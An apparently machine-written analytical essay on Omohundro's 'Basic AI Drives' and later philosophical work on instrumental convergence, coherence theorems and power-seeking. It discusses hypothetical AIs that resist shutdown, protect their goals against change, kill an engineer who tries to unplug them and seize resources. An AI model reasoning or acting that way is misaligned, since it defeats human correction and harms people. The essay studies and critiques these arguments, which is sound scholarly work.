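# How much confidence Omohundro's "Basic AI Drives" deserves as a philosophical prediction

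## Omohundro's argument and the 2014 verdict on it

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would try to improve itself, keep its goals unchanged, avoid shutdown and acquire resources, whatever goal its designers gave it. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that an advanced AI will have them unless its designers counteract them. A drive in this sense need not involve feelings. The short paper appeared in February 2008 in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence. Philosophers now often discuss the idea as instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, because these help with almost any goal.

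Omohundro made a prediction about machines that did not yet exist, based on reasoning rather than experiments. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) assessed it as one of five case studies in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. The other four were the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched AI as a field, Hubert Dreyfus's early attack on AI research, John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment and Ray Kurzweil's forecasts from 1999. They found it nearly certain that an AI could develop the drives Omohundro described, but concluded that his claim that an AI very likely would develop them needs extra assumptions he had not defended.

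### The chess robot

Omohundro's running example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. In the transcript of his 2008 conference talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he defines an intelligent system as one that tries to achieve a goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it. Neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms all count. The system also needs some ability to predict the results of its actions, and the rest of Omohundro's argument depends on this ability.

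He starts with self-improvement. A powerful enough robot could change its own software and hardware. Finding a better search algorithm takes some effort once, but the algorithm helps in every later game, so the robot's chess goal gives it a reason to look for one. Omohundro considers two ways to prevent this and thinks neither would work. Designers could lock the robot out of its own code, but an intelligent system would treat the lock as another problem to solve. They could also give the robot a kind of revulsion to changing its code, but it might then build a separate machine to run the improved computations, or add a new layer of software on top of the old one and modify only that.

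Self-modification is also dangerous for the robot. A change that subtly altered its goal would spoil every later game, judged by the goal it has now. Its designers may have left that goal buried in a complicated program, where a rewrite could easily damage it. A robot that expects further rewrites therefore has reason to study its own workings and state its goal explicitly before it changes anything.

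Real situations involve trade-offs, and a bare goal such as "play chess" does not settle them. If the robot is also supposed to play checkers, it needs some way to weigh one game against the other. Economists use a utility function for this: a rule that gives each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is to the agent. Most actions have uncertain outcomes, so the agent also needs probabilities. If U(o) is the utility of outcome o, and P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome given action a, then the expected utility of the action is

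EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

summed over all the possible outcomes. An expected utility maximiser is an agent that always picks the action with the highest total. Suppose, for illustration, that the robot counts each win as 1 and can spend a week either playing, for a sure 30 wins, or studying a new opening. If it gives the study a 60% chance of bringing 100 extra wins over its lifetime and a 40% chance of bringing none, studying has an expected utility of 60, and the robot studies.

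To argue that a self-improving system would end up as an agent of this kind, Omohundro appeals to the expected utility theorem, which goes back to John von Neumann's work on the foundations of economics in the 1940s. In Omohundro's version, an agent must behave as if it were maximising expected utility, for some utility function and some set of probabilities that it updates on evidence, or else it is open to exploitation, meaning that it can lose resources with no compensating benefit by its own values. His simplest example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. The traveller drives in circles, using up time and fuel without ever ending up anywhere better.

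In markets and in evolution, competitors punish weaknesses like this only when somebody is already exploiting them. A machine that can inspect its own design could look for all of its weaknesses in advance and remove those that didn't take too many resources to repair. Omohundro had made the case at greater length in *Paper on the nature of self improving artificial intelligence* (2007), which argued that self-improvement pushes systems towards an architecture taken from von Neumann's microeconomics. In the 2008 paper, systems strive only to *approximate* rational economic behaviour, because computing the expected utility of every action would take far too much computation.

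Once the robot is an expected utility maximiser, the remaining drives follow quickly. One is the drive to protect its utility function. The robot judges every option by its current utility function, U. If it replaced U with another function, V, its later self would choose the actions that score best on V. Those actions can at most match the best available score on U, and they will usually score lower. So the robot keeps U. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro 2013), the chess robot resists an attempt to make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

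This reasoning depends on how the designers wrote the utility function. If they told the robot to maximize the number in its win counter, it could raise the number without playing chess. Omohundro compares that robot to the laboratory rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their own pleasure centres and refused food. A robot whose utility function refers to games actually won has no reason to change the counter, since it can predict that doing so wins no games.

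The argument about shutdown is simpler. An unplugged robot wins no games, so almost any action that keeps the power on has higher expected utility than letting it go off. If one engineer keeps trying to unplug the robot, it has a reason to kill that engineer, and a utility function that covers only chess assigns no penalty to murder. The robot also has a reason to acquire resources, because nearly every goal is easier to reach with more space, time, matter and usable energy. It could use more computing power, and money for chess books and tutors, and in the 2013 version this leads it to break into computers and rob banks. The robot does harm because of what its designers left out of the utility function, even though no one programmed it to be hostile.

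### Omohundro's own qualifications

In his 2008 abstract, Omohundro writes that the drives will appear in advanced AI systems "of any design", but he defines them as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". His prediction would therefore still be right if engineers learned to counteract the drives routinely and AI systems hardly ever showed them. He has never argued that this engineering is hopeless. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) says he has seen no evidence that aligning an AI's goals with human values is extremely hard, although simple proposals tend to bring the same behaviour back in a more complicated form.

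He also allows for three odd cases in which a system would change its own utility function. All of them arise because the function is physically stored in the machine.

- **A utility function about itself.** Imagine a system whose utility is the total time for which its stored utility function has the value zero. The best thing it can do is overwrite the function with zero. After that it has no reason to do anything.
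- **Storage costs.** If the utility function takes up a large share of the machine's memory, the system might delete parts that it never expects to use.
- **Threats.** Carl Shulman pointed out to Omohundro that a system in a conflict might gain by adding a taste for retribution, even costly retribution, and then showing the new function to its opponent. The threat becomes credible and may deter an attack.

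Omohundro regards the first two as unlikely in practice and calls the third more interesting. By 2013 he had added some less exotic possibilities. A very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products. A defeated military system might prefer a modified utility function to destruction, and a criminal system might add law-abiding terms to its utility function to stay out of prison. He still describes the exceptions as "rare and artificial", but these later ones don't seem to be either. In each, someone has enough power over the system to make accepting a changed goal its better option, and developers who can still switch a system off have that kind of power. Omohundro's own account therefore implies that the drive to protect one's goals is weaker in a system that other agents can overpower.

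The 2016 restatement is much shorter than the original and reduces each drive to a single conditional. The one for self-protection is roughly that if a system has the goal of playing chess well, it should try to stay switched on, because it cannot play once someone has switched it off. There are matching sentences for gaining resources, resisting changes of goal, making copies and improving one's algorithms. None of them mentions a utility function. A system with a goal and a little foresight has some reason to avoid shutdown even if its preferences are muddled, so an objection to the utility-maximiser step would not rule out every drive. But these sentences are about what a system *should* do, given its goal. They become a forecast only if one adds that real systems will recognise this reason and that nothing else in them will outweigh it.

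Omohundro also says there that the same drives apply to anything that tries to accomplish something, including companies, committees, insect hives and bacteria. That suggests a comparison with goal-seekers we already know, and Armstrong and colleagues made one with humans.

### What kind of prediction it is

Armstrong and colleagues count any falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, whether or not it gives a date. They reason that someone who believes a prediction should expect to see different things from someone who doesn't. They sort AI predictions into four types.

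| Type | What the predictor claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines and outcome predictions | A given milestone will arrive by a given date | An AI will pass the Turing test by 2000 |
| Scenarios | If certain conditions hold, certain outcomes will follow | Human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy will cause mass unemployment |
| Plans | If someone carries out a given plan, it will succeed | Scanning a human brain and simulating the scan will produce AI |
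| Issues and metastatements | Some or all approaches to AI face a certain problem, or the field as a whole has a certain feature | Generic AIs will have certain, potentially dangerous, behaviours |

The example in the last row is Omohundro's own paper.

They also list six methods of prediction. A predictor using a causal model works out an end state from known facts, as physicists do. One using a non-causal model extends a trend without explaining it; their example is Moore's law, the long-running growth in the power of computer chips. One taking the outside view groups several cases together and expects the next to be similar. The other methods are philosophical argument, expert judgement and non-expert judgement, which includes the judgement of experts speaking outside their own field. Many predictors combine several methods.

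Armstrong and colleagues classify Omohundro's case as "issues and metastatements, using philosophical arguments and expert judgement". They note that he has expertise in mathematics and machine learning but none directly in philosophy. They also find that he uses the outside view without saying so, since he puts all utility-maximising agents into one class and expects them to behave similarly. Earlier in the paper, they remark that predictors rarely justify such groupings beyond saying that the cases look alike. Omohundro's argument relies heavily on the grouping, because the class includes both a chess robot and an agent with a utility function as intricate as human morality.

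Armstrong and colleagues do not call the argument deductive, and they list expert judgement among its supports. A valid proof from agreed premises would not need that support, but because the argument uses von Neumann's theorem, a reader could easily take it for something close to a proof that any system with goals will have the drives. Their general view is that many predictions by AI experts are logically incomplete. Some premises are open to dispute, some inferences are loose, and experts use their judgement to fill the gaps. They think such predictions can still have value, because trained judgement may be the best tool available in so hard a field. The critic's job is to find the hidden assumptions, which are the premises that an argument needs but that its author does not state or defend. Making these explicit usually leaves a more modest prediction that is more likely to be true.

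### The weak claim and the strong claim

Armstrong and colleagues first split the thesis into a weak claim, that an AI of a generic design could end up with the AI drives, and a strong claim, that it very likely would.

They judge the weak claim nearly certain. Omohundro describes a path from an ordinary goal to self-improvement, utility maximisation and the pursuit of resources, and each step makes the AI better at achieving that goal. The path doesn't require a fault in the AI's original programming or depend on anything specific to chess. Only unusual goals, or goals designed to prevent this outcome, would safely rule it out.

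The reasoning seems sound, but the weak claim is nearly certain partly because it rules out so little. Even a thousand AIs that let their operators switch them off would not refute it. Armstrong and colleagues hold that a prediction should constrain expectations, and the weak claim barely does. Still, Omohundro's abstract opens with the idea that AI systems with harmless goals will be harmless, and the weak claim is enough to show that this isn't guaranteed. In their introduction, Armstrong and colleagues similarly judge his predictions to be much better as warnings of what could happen than as statements of what must happen.

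The strong claim would tell us far more, and it needs four hidden assumptions, which Armstrong and colleagues draw out:

1. Superintelligent AIs would have different motivations from a significant share of humans, or else ordinary humans raised to superintelligence would develop the drives too.
2. For an AI, becoming harder to exploit is worth the possible disadvantages of becoming an expected utility maximiser.
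3. Realistic AI agents with utility functions are similar enough for meaningful general claims to hold of almost all of them.
4. Such agents would have the drives very strongly, and would sacrifice anything else to their goals.

Armstrong and colleagues deny that Omohundro has established these claims, but they do not call any of them false. They describe the first as potentially plausible, though Omohundro offers no real evidence for it. They also think it a fairly justified guess that AI goals will be simpler than human morality, which would support the last two. They give no number for how likely the drives are, which leaves open every probability between "could" and "very likely would." Even a one-in-five chance that an advanced AI develops these drives would matter enormously if the drives are as dangerous as Omohundro thinks.

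Armstrong and colleagues apply the same distinction to a related thesis, which they credit to Roman Yampolskiy, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marvin Minsky among others, that generic AIs would behave dangerously unless programmed exceptionally well. As another kind of evidence, they point out that critics had often proposed easy ways to remove the danger, some of them in conference question sessions, and that defenders had been able to find flaws every time. They reason that if experts keep producing bad counter-arguments, the next one is probably bad too, especially if it looks obvious. Omohundro tells similar stories about people at his talks who stood up, red in the face, to shout that economics does not describe intelligence. This evidence is fairly weak. Quick objections from an audience are easy to refute, and a failed attempt to show that AIs could not be dangerous does little to show that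 they very likely would be. Armstrong and colleagues do not treat it as proof either, and conclude only that AI designers would do well to keep both theses in mind.

### The drives as a simplified model

Armstrong and colleagues end their discussion of the drives with another reading of Omohundro, in which he may have described how simplified artificial agents behave in general, much as economists describe simplified buyers and sellers. Economists draw supply and demand curves for people who know what they want and respond smoothly to prices. Real shoppers are messier, but the curves are still useful. On this reading, Omohundro's account could be false of every real AI and still help people predict what real AIs will do. A designer would have to explain how and why a particular system departs from the simplified agent, and could then ask whether the departure makes the system safer.

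Treating the argument as a simplified model suits it well, because Omohundro took his tools from microeconomics, and a tendency that holds "unless explicitly counteracted" is much like an economist's claim that holds other things being equal. It also changes what would count against him. One robot that accepts shutdown doesn't discredit a simplified model if somebody can say which feature of the robot accounts for the difference. If such robots kept turning up and nobody could explain them, the model would be a poor one. Economists can check their models against actual prices and sales. Armstrong and colleagues had no comparable data in 2014 because the machines in question did not exist, so their case for the model's usefulness rested, like the strong claim, on a judgement about which features of real agents a model can safely leave out.

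## Whether an AI would turn itself into a utility maximiser

Armstrong and colleagues had no advanced AI to examine, so they tested the argument on humans. Some philosophers, including Armstrong, had argued that an AI could have any motivation a human can have. If that is right, and if having a goal and intelligence is enough to produce the drives, humans should have the drives too.

Humans fit the thesis poorly, since they do not maximise expected utility. The closest case may be financial traders, who try to maximise expected money, but only at work. Few people make much effort to become more rational, and some have avoided it on principle. The Puritan John Cotton warned that learning and wit made people fitter to act for Satan. Others trade some of their mental ability for other pleasures, and many reject high-powered careers. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro called self-improvement something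 like a force of nature and mentioned that the human self-improvement industry was worth $8 billion. Armstrong and colleagues reply that if people who want to improve themselves count as evidence for the thesis, people who don't should count against it.

An early reader of the case study thought that several of these examples missed the point. Omohundro's drives are towards things that are useful for getting other things. Someone who drinks gives up a clear head, which is useful, for something they enjoy for its own sake. That doesn't show they never wanted a clear head, just as spending savings on a holiday doesn't show that someone never wanted money. Turning down a well-paid career can also maximise utility, since utility is not income. The same reader added that self-improvement is often not worthwhile for humans, because they face limits that an AI would not. Study uses up years of a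 short working life, mental ability declines with age, and most people care much less about the distant future than about the present.

Omohundro's explanation is that most people have much richer goals than the chess robot. They balance a narrow aim such as winning at chess against compassion and other concerns. He adds that laws usually restrain the people who lack such concerns.

These replies save the drives from refutation but make the strong claim harder to defend. If a person's other wants can outweigh the drive to self-improvement, so could an AI's, and how often that happens will depend on what AIs want. On Omohundro's explanation too, an AI with goals as varied as a person's might show the drives no more strongly than people do. But the human test shows only that some possible AIs would lack strong drives, not how many of the AIs that people actually build would lack them. Nor has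 anyone seen what an ordinary person would do with superhuman intelligence and the ability to rewrite their own mind.

### From circular preferences to a utility function

A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent with inconsistent preferences worse off by its own standards, even though it finds each trade acceptable. The standard example is Omohundro's traveller, whose preferences among Memphis, New York and Chicago run in a circle. Suppose she starts in Chicago with $300 and will always pay a $10 fare to reach a city she likes better. She pays to go to New York, then to Memphis, then back to Chicago, where she now has $270. After ten such rounds she has no money left.

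She could fix this by dropping one of the three preferences. Omohundro draws a much broader conclusion, that only an expected utility maximiser is safe from such losses, and both he and Armstrong and colleagues present this as the expected utility theorem. But von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a different theorem, about an agent's preferences among lotteries, which are outcomes with probabilities attached. Their theorem has four axioms.

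| Axiom | What it requires | Someone who breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any lotteries X and Y, the agent prefers X, prefers Y or is exactly indifferent | A person who has no ranking of a career in music against one in medicine |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z | The traveller |
| Independence | If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance p of X (and otherwise Z) to the same chance of Y (and otherwise Z) | A person who prefers tea to coffee, but would rather toss a coin for coffee or cake than for tea or cake |
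| Continuity | If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse | A person who prefers $100 to $1, but would not give up the $1 for a shot at $100 at any risk of death, however small |

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. It is not about trades or losses. Connecting the axioms to losses requires a separate money-pump argument for each axiom, and those arguments rely on assumptions about which trades the agent will meet and how it will respond. Even if they all worked, they would show only that an agent can lose by breaking an axiom. They would leave open whether an AI would rebuild itself to avoid such losses.

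### Four reasons an AI might not convert

Armstrong and colleagues concentrate on that last question, and they give four reasons why the answer could be no.

Limited computation is one obstacle to an AI turning itself into a utility maximiser, as Omohundro concedes. A robot that receives one of ten possible observations and takes one of ten possible actions at each of 20 moments has 10⁴⁰ possible histories. An agent that can only approximate a utility maximiser gets only part of the benefit of being one.

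The second is that the agent could lose something it values. A utility maximiser will sacrifice anything outside its utility function for the smallest gain in expected utility. To become one, an agent would have to write its values as a utility function, and it may leave something out. Its later selves would then sacrifice whatever was missing, more thoroughly with each round of self-improvement. An agent with a limited understanding of itself might reasonably decide not to take the risk. Omohundro's own warning about careless self-modification applies here.

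Thirdly, an agent that someone could exploit in theory may lose very little in practice. People buy extended warranties and fall for marketing gimmicks, but they rarely lose money to the same blatant trick repeatedly. A full utility maximiser would not tolerate even small avoidable losses, but an agent that isn't one yet has no reason to share that attitude.

Finally, agents might agree to give up some individual rationality for group cohesion. Armstrong and colleagues think the case for becoming a utility maximiser is strongest in a fiercely competitive environment, where rivals would actually exploit a weakness.

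An invented example shows how the second and third reasons combine. Suppose an AI loses $1,000 a year through inconsistent choices and expects to run for 50 years, so that converting would save it $50,000. Suppose also that it puts a 1% chance on the conversion permanently deleting something it values at $10 million. The expected loss is $100,000, and the AI does better to stay as it is. If it could reduce the chance of a mistake below 0.5%, converting would pay. Converting would also pay if a competitor learned to take $5,000 a year from it. (This calculation uses expected values, but an agent can compare two rough costs without being a utility maximiser in everything it does.)

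Omohundro argues that a self-improving system would make repairs that take few resources without waiting for pressure from a competitor. In 2013 Omohundro described any irrationality as an opportunity for self-improvement, and rational systems as "a kind of attracting surface" towards which self-improving systems move as they gain resources. This answers the objection about small losses well, because an easy repair is worth making even if it saves little. It also helps with the objection about limited computation, since a bigger machine can approximate a utility maximiser more closely. It is a weaker answer to the worry that repairs could change the agent's values. Omohundro judges whether a repair is worthwhile by the resources it takes, which leaves out the risk of permanently changing what the agent pursues. Greater self-understanding might reduce that risk, but then the AI has a reason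 to delay the repairs until it understands itself better.

His answer also assumes that an agent that has made all the repairs will be a utility maximiser. That follows only if violating any one of the four axioms is a weakness.

### Thornley on incomplete preferences

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that an agent with incomplete preferences need not choose a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley reviewed the theorems that AI safety researchers had cited for the claim that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk choosing a dominated strategy, and concluded that none of them supports it. Some, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, have nothing to do with dominated strategies. The Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses,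 but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Thornley traces the claim to Omohundro's longer 2007 paper, which tried to derive a utility function solely from avoiding vulnerabilities. He finds that Omohundro overlooked completeness. Ruling out circular preferences like the traveller's does not produce a single ranking of all the options, because some pairs may remain unranked.

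Thornley calls this a preferential gap, which differs from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will choose the first if it gains an extra dollar. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may prefer neither, and they have a preferential gap if adding a dollar to the egg still leaves them without a preference.

An agent with gaps in its preferences might fall into a money pump, but it can protect itself with a simple policy of never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Suppose it holds the egg and a dollar. It has no preference between that and the album, so it might swap. It also has no preference between the album and the egg alone, so it might swap again and end up a dollar poorer. Its preferences never required either swap, whereas the traveller preferred her next city every time. If the agent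 follows the policy, it refuses the second swap and keeps the album, because it likes the egg alone less than the egg and the dollar it gave up.

Following this policy could force the agent to act against its preferences only if the policy ruled out one remaining option, because the agent had turned down something better, and left only options that the agent likes even less. Everything left would then be worse than what the agent turned down, and an agent that saw the trades coming would not have turned that option down. Thornley therefore has to assume in his proof that the agent knows in advance which trades it will be offered, can predict its own later choices and has transitive strict preferences. If an agent lacks the knowledge or the foresight, he argues, we can blame its losses on that and not on its preferences.

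Completeness also matters for the other axioms. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book is the most careful recent defence of money-pump arguments, and its arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume complete preferences. Incomplete preferences could matter for shutdown too. A robot with complete preferences will usually prefer either staying on or being switched off, so it has some reason to influence the switch. A robot that doesn't rank those two options need not give up anything to affect which one happens.

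One critic responded to Thornley with a small theorem about an agent that has a price for moving from any possible world to any other. If the agent can't be money-pumped, and it would pay to move from world A to world B and from B to C, then it must demand payment to move from C back to A. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it only rules out cyclic preferences. It assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every move. They ended up agreeing about the mathematics and disagreeing mainly about whether "there are no coherence theorems" was a fair way to describe it. A follow-up essay, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, states the disputed claim more precisely and proves it false in general.

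### Would an agent fill in its gaps?

The best defence of Omohundro's step accepts that an agent's preferences can have gaps and argues that the agent would do better to fill them. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth once saw nothing wrong with an agent that keeps whichever pizza it has, anchovy or mushroom, and never trades one for the other. Four years later, in *Why Not Subagents?*, he argues that such an agent can use contracts, precommitment or self-modification to make its preferences more complete, and that it will then do strictly better even by its original preferences.

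Suppose an AI has two aims, clearing waste from a river and copying old books, and no way of weighing one against the other. Tomorrow a coin toss will decide which of two offers it gets. One would clear ten more tonnes of waste but mean one fewer book copied, and the other would add ten books but mean one less tonne cleared. If the AI keeps what it has whenever it can't compare two options, it will refuse either offer. If it commits today to accept whichever one comes, it gains an average of 4.5 tonnes and 4.5 books, which is better by both aims. After enough commitments like this one, it would behave as if it had an exchange rate between waste and books.

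An agent of Thornley's kind can get the same gain without changing its preferences. Since it has no preference between accepting and refusing, it can plan to accept and stick to that plan. The disagreement is about what an agent does when it has no preference. An agent that always keeps what it has misses good trades, so it has a reason to fill the gaps in its preferences, but one that can follow a plan that takes account of its earlier choices can leave them open. The mathematics doesn't settle which of these an advanced AI would do, and the answer may well depend on how people train it. Even an AI that fills gaps has reason to fill only those that come up in trades it expects. For example, it could commit to giving up one book for ten tonnes without settling whether one book is worth one tonne.

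### How far the pressure goes

Thornley's argument is about whether an AI needs a utility function to avoid sure losses. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2023) also asks whether an AI would avoid all such losses. Bales is less worried than Thornley about the completeness axiom, because he suspects that the money pump against incomplete preferences works for the purpose of modelling how an AI would behave. He singles out the continuity axiom instead, and finds that nobody has produced a true money pump against agents that violate it. For example, an agent that will not accept any risk of a particular disaster will pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of it, and the same penny to remove a risk of 0.01% or of one in a trillion. This is not a guaranteed loss, though it may look foolish, because the agent gets a little more safety for its penny.

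Bales doubts that an AI would rewrite itself in the way Omohundro imagined, so he also looks for pressure towards consistency in the process that produces it. Developers work to make their systems more capable, companies keep the ones that perform best, and AI itself helps with the training. These pressures should remove some exploitable behaviour, but Bales thinks they would probably stop well short of removing all of it, because full consistency protects an agent less than one might expect and has greater drawbacks.

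Consistent preferences give an agent limited protection because most exploitation in real life doesn't use money pumps. Fraudsters lie, skilled investors profit from knowing more than the people they trade with, and powerful states make threats. An agent with perfectly consistent preferences is still exposed to all of these. It might benefit more from putting effort into learning about financial markets than into making its preferences consistent.

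One of the drawbacks applies only to agents that are already inconsistent. Such an agent has a reason to want a consistent successor, but it also has a reason to object to any particular one. Suppose the traveller could design a successor that prefers Memphis to Chicago, which breaks the circle. The successor would pay to go from Chicago to Memphis, but the traveller prefers Chicago, so by her standards it would be paying to end up somewhere worse.

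Bales offers company boards as evidence that inconsistency can survive competition. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. If the three form a board that votes by majority, the board has circular preferences even if each member is consistent. Companies compete ruthlessly, yet many of their boards vote this way, presumably because the inconsistency rarely harms them much or because voting has other advantages. Bales also cites findings that many animals come closer than humans to satisfying the axioms, perhaps because a more intelligent agent has more complicated preferences to keep in order. He calls these considerations "handwavey", and Omohundro could reply that a board, unlike an AI that modifies itself, cannot inspect and rewrite its members. The board example is still evidence against the idea that strong competition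 alone produces a utility maximiser.

Bales ends with a weaker claim he finds more plausible, that the risk of exploitation will probably push advanced AIs closer to expected utility maximisation than they would otherwise have been, though not necessarily very close. He expects the push to be stronger in situations an AI often meets, and stronger still where someone is likely to take advantage of it. An AI that trades money every day could therefore have very consistent preferences about money but no settled preference between outcomes it has never had to choose between.

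## Whether most goals would lead an AI to seek power, and how strongly

Even if an advanced AI maximises expected utility, we can't predict what it will do from that alone because, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, any sequence of decisions maximises some utility function. A robot that switches itself off every day at noon maximises a function that gives 1 to histories in which it does this and 0 to all others. To predict that AIs will protect themselves and acquire resources, Omohundro has to assume something about which utility functions they will have. Two of the hidden assumptions from 2014 fill this gap. One is that some general claim holds of almost all realistic utility maximisers, and the other is that their drives would be strong enough to override everything else. Armstrong and colleagues find it plausible that most such agents would seek extra power and resources, but add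 that this is a problem only if they do so dangerously, for instance if people die as a result.

In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general claim its best-known form, which he called instrumental convergence. He held that survival, unchanged goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for agents with very different final goals (the things they want for their own sake). He inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue these five aims. That inference is shaky, because agents don't always pursue what would help them. The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money.

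In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) made an early attempt to state the thesis mathematically. They divide the universe into regions, where the agent's actions can use up or produce resources. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it gives to the final state of each region. Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in one region, can get more resources out of it than it puts in, and could use them to do better elsewhere than it otherwise could. Then every optimal strategy takes resources from that region. If the agent does care about the region, but nothing that happens there can change its utility by more than Δu, it will still take resources whenever they bring a gain of more than Δu elsewhere. For example, an agent that could lose at most 5 units of utility from what happens to the people in a region would interfere there to gain 6 elsewhere.

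In their worked example, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, and can use a unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1. It wants 1s in the regions it cares about. If it doesn't care about a region, it burns all the bits there, or all but one, as long as there are enough 0s to change elsewhere. If it does care, it sets as many bits as it can to 1 and burns nearly all the rest. In either case, people who lived in that region and wanted some other pattern would not get it.

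Benson-Tilsen and Soares use this model to answer critics who expect a powerful AI to leave humans alone because space holds far more energy than Earth. They reply that the AI could take both, and would trade with humans only while trade brought in more resources than force. But the agent in the model can always find the best strategy, which no real system can do. The theorem also assumes how much the agent cares about each region, so it doesn't show how many AIs would fail to care enough about the region with humans in it to leave it alone.

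### Counting reward functions

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid assuming what an agent cares about by counting possible goals. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model in machine learning in which an agent moves among a finite number of states. Its action in each state determines the next state, or the probability of each possible next state. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal agent acts to collect the most reward over time.

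In an invented case with four final outcomes, an agent can let its operators shut it down for good, or it can stay on and settle in one of three other states, A, B or C. It cares only about its long-run average reward, and no two outcomes tie. Shutdown comes first in six of the 24 possible rankings of the outcomes. In the other 18, or three quarters, the agent does best by staying on. It doesn't need to value being on for its own sake, because it can't reach A, B or C once it is off. With 99 alternatives to shutdown, shutdown would come first in only one ranking in a hundred.

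The general proof swaps rewards. If a reward function makes shutdown best, then exchanging the reward for shutdown with the reward for A, an outcome the agent can reach only by staying on, makes staying on best. So among all the ways of shuffling a given set of rewards, at least as many favour staying on as favour shutdown. Turner and colleagues mean "most" in this sense when they claim that most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. They define the power of a state as, roughly, the average over many reward functions of the best reward an agent could get from there, and they prove that actions which keep more options open tend to lead to states with more power. In Pac-Man, for example, the game ends when a ghost catches the player, while a living player can still reach thousands of other situations. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of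 them look nothing like the game's usual score.

These theorems are about optimal agents in finite models, and trained systems are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues prove that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown, but they only conjecture the most dangerous part of Omohundro's thesis, that such agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of everyone else. They also acknowledge that their count treats all the shuffled versions of a reward function alike, although designers usually try to specify a good one. They reply that designers may still find it hard to specify a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

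### Dreamland

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) objects to the counting itself. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep, and an agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If nine Dreamland states replace shutdown in the invented case, there are twelve outcomes, and the best one is in Dreamland in three quarters of the rankings.

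If most AIs really would go to Dreamland, developers could easily avert the danger by offering them one. A more natural reply is that an intelligent agent would see nine ways of counting sheep as much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply but thinks it gives up the counting argument. If nine idle states can matter to the agent no more than one, then the number of states a modeller assigns to each option is a poor guide to what the agent will choose. A defender could say that a working AI will probably care about the differences between the outcomes open to it, because people build AIs to do things in the world. That seems right, but it assumes something about the goals of AIs, and the counting argument was supposed to work without such assumptions.

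Thorstad also argues that the count is weak evidence of which goals training would produce. Suppose he could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and that he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Helping her comes out best in only a quarter of the ways to assign those values to the four acts, as shutdown did in the invented case with four outcomes. That doesn't mean he was three times as likely to become a criminal as a helpful passer-by, because his upbringing did not assign the values at random. Adding more crimes to the list would not make him much more likely to commit one. An AI that learns its values from reasonably well-chosen training may be just as unlikely to end up with a shuffled version of the values it was meant to learn.

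This is a strong objection to treating the count as a probability, but it doesn't show that training will go well. Thorstad thinks that even if its training and capacity for moral learning were imperfect, a superintelligent AI would reliably conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. But an AI could fully understand why people would think this without caring about it.

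### Agents with random goals

Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that an AI's desires are a random sample of all possible desires, and still finds little support for most of Bostrom's list. In a one-off choice between two options, such an agent is as likely to prefer one as the other. In more complicated decisions, he finds biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping one's present desires and having more choices later. But an agent that tends to keep its choices open won't necessarily protect its life. Suppose it can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Other things being equal, random desires favour roulette, because it can lead to many more choices. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or resources, and concludes that the thesis is mostly false. His results support only one of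 Omohundro's drives, the protection of one's goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute even that one, arguing that an agent can be rational in pursuing its goals without preserving them.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the thesis against Gallow and an earlier paper by Thorstad. He also imagines an expected utility maximiser with random goals. His definition of "random" doesn't favour any outcome over another or rule out any pattern of preferences except indifference to everything. He measures power by the range of lotteries that the agent can bring about. He proves that if one situation offers every lottery that another offers and more, the agent is more likely to choose the wider set, because it can never do worse with that set and for some utility functions it does better. If the wider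 set extends the narrower one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to get it.

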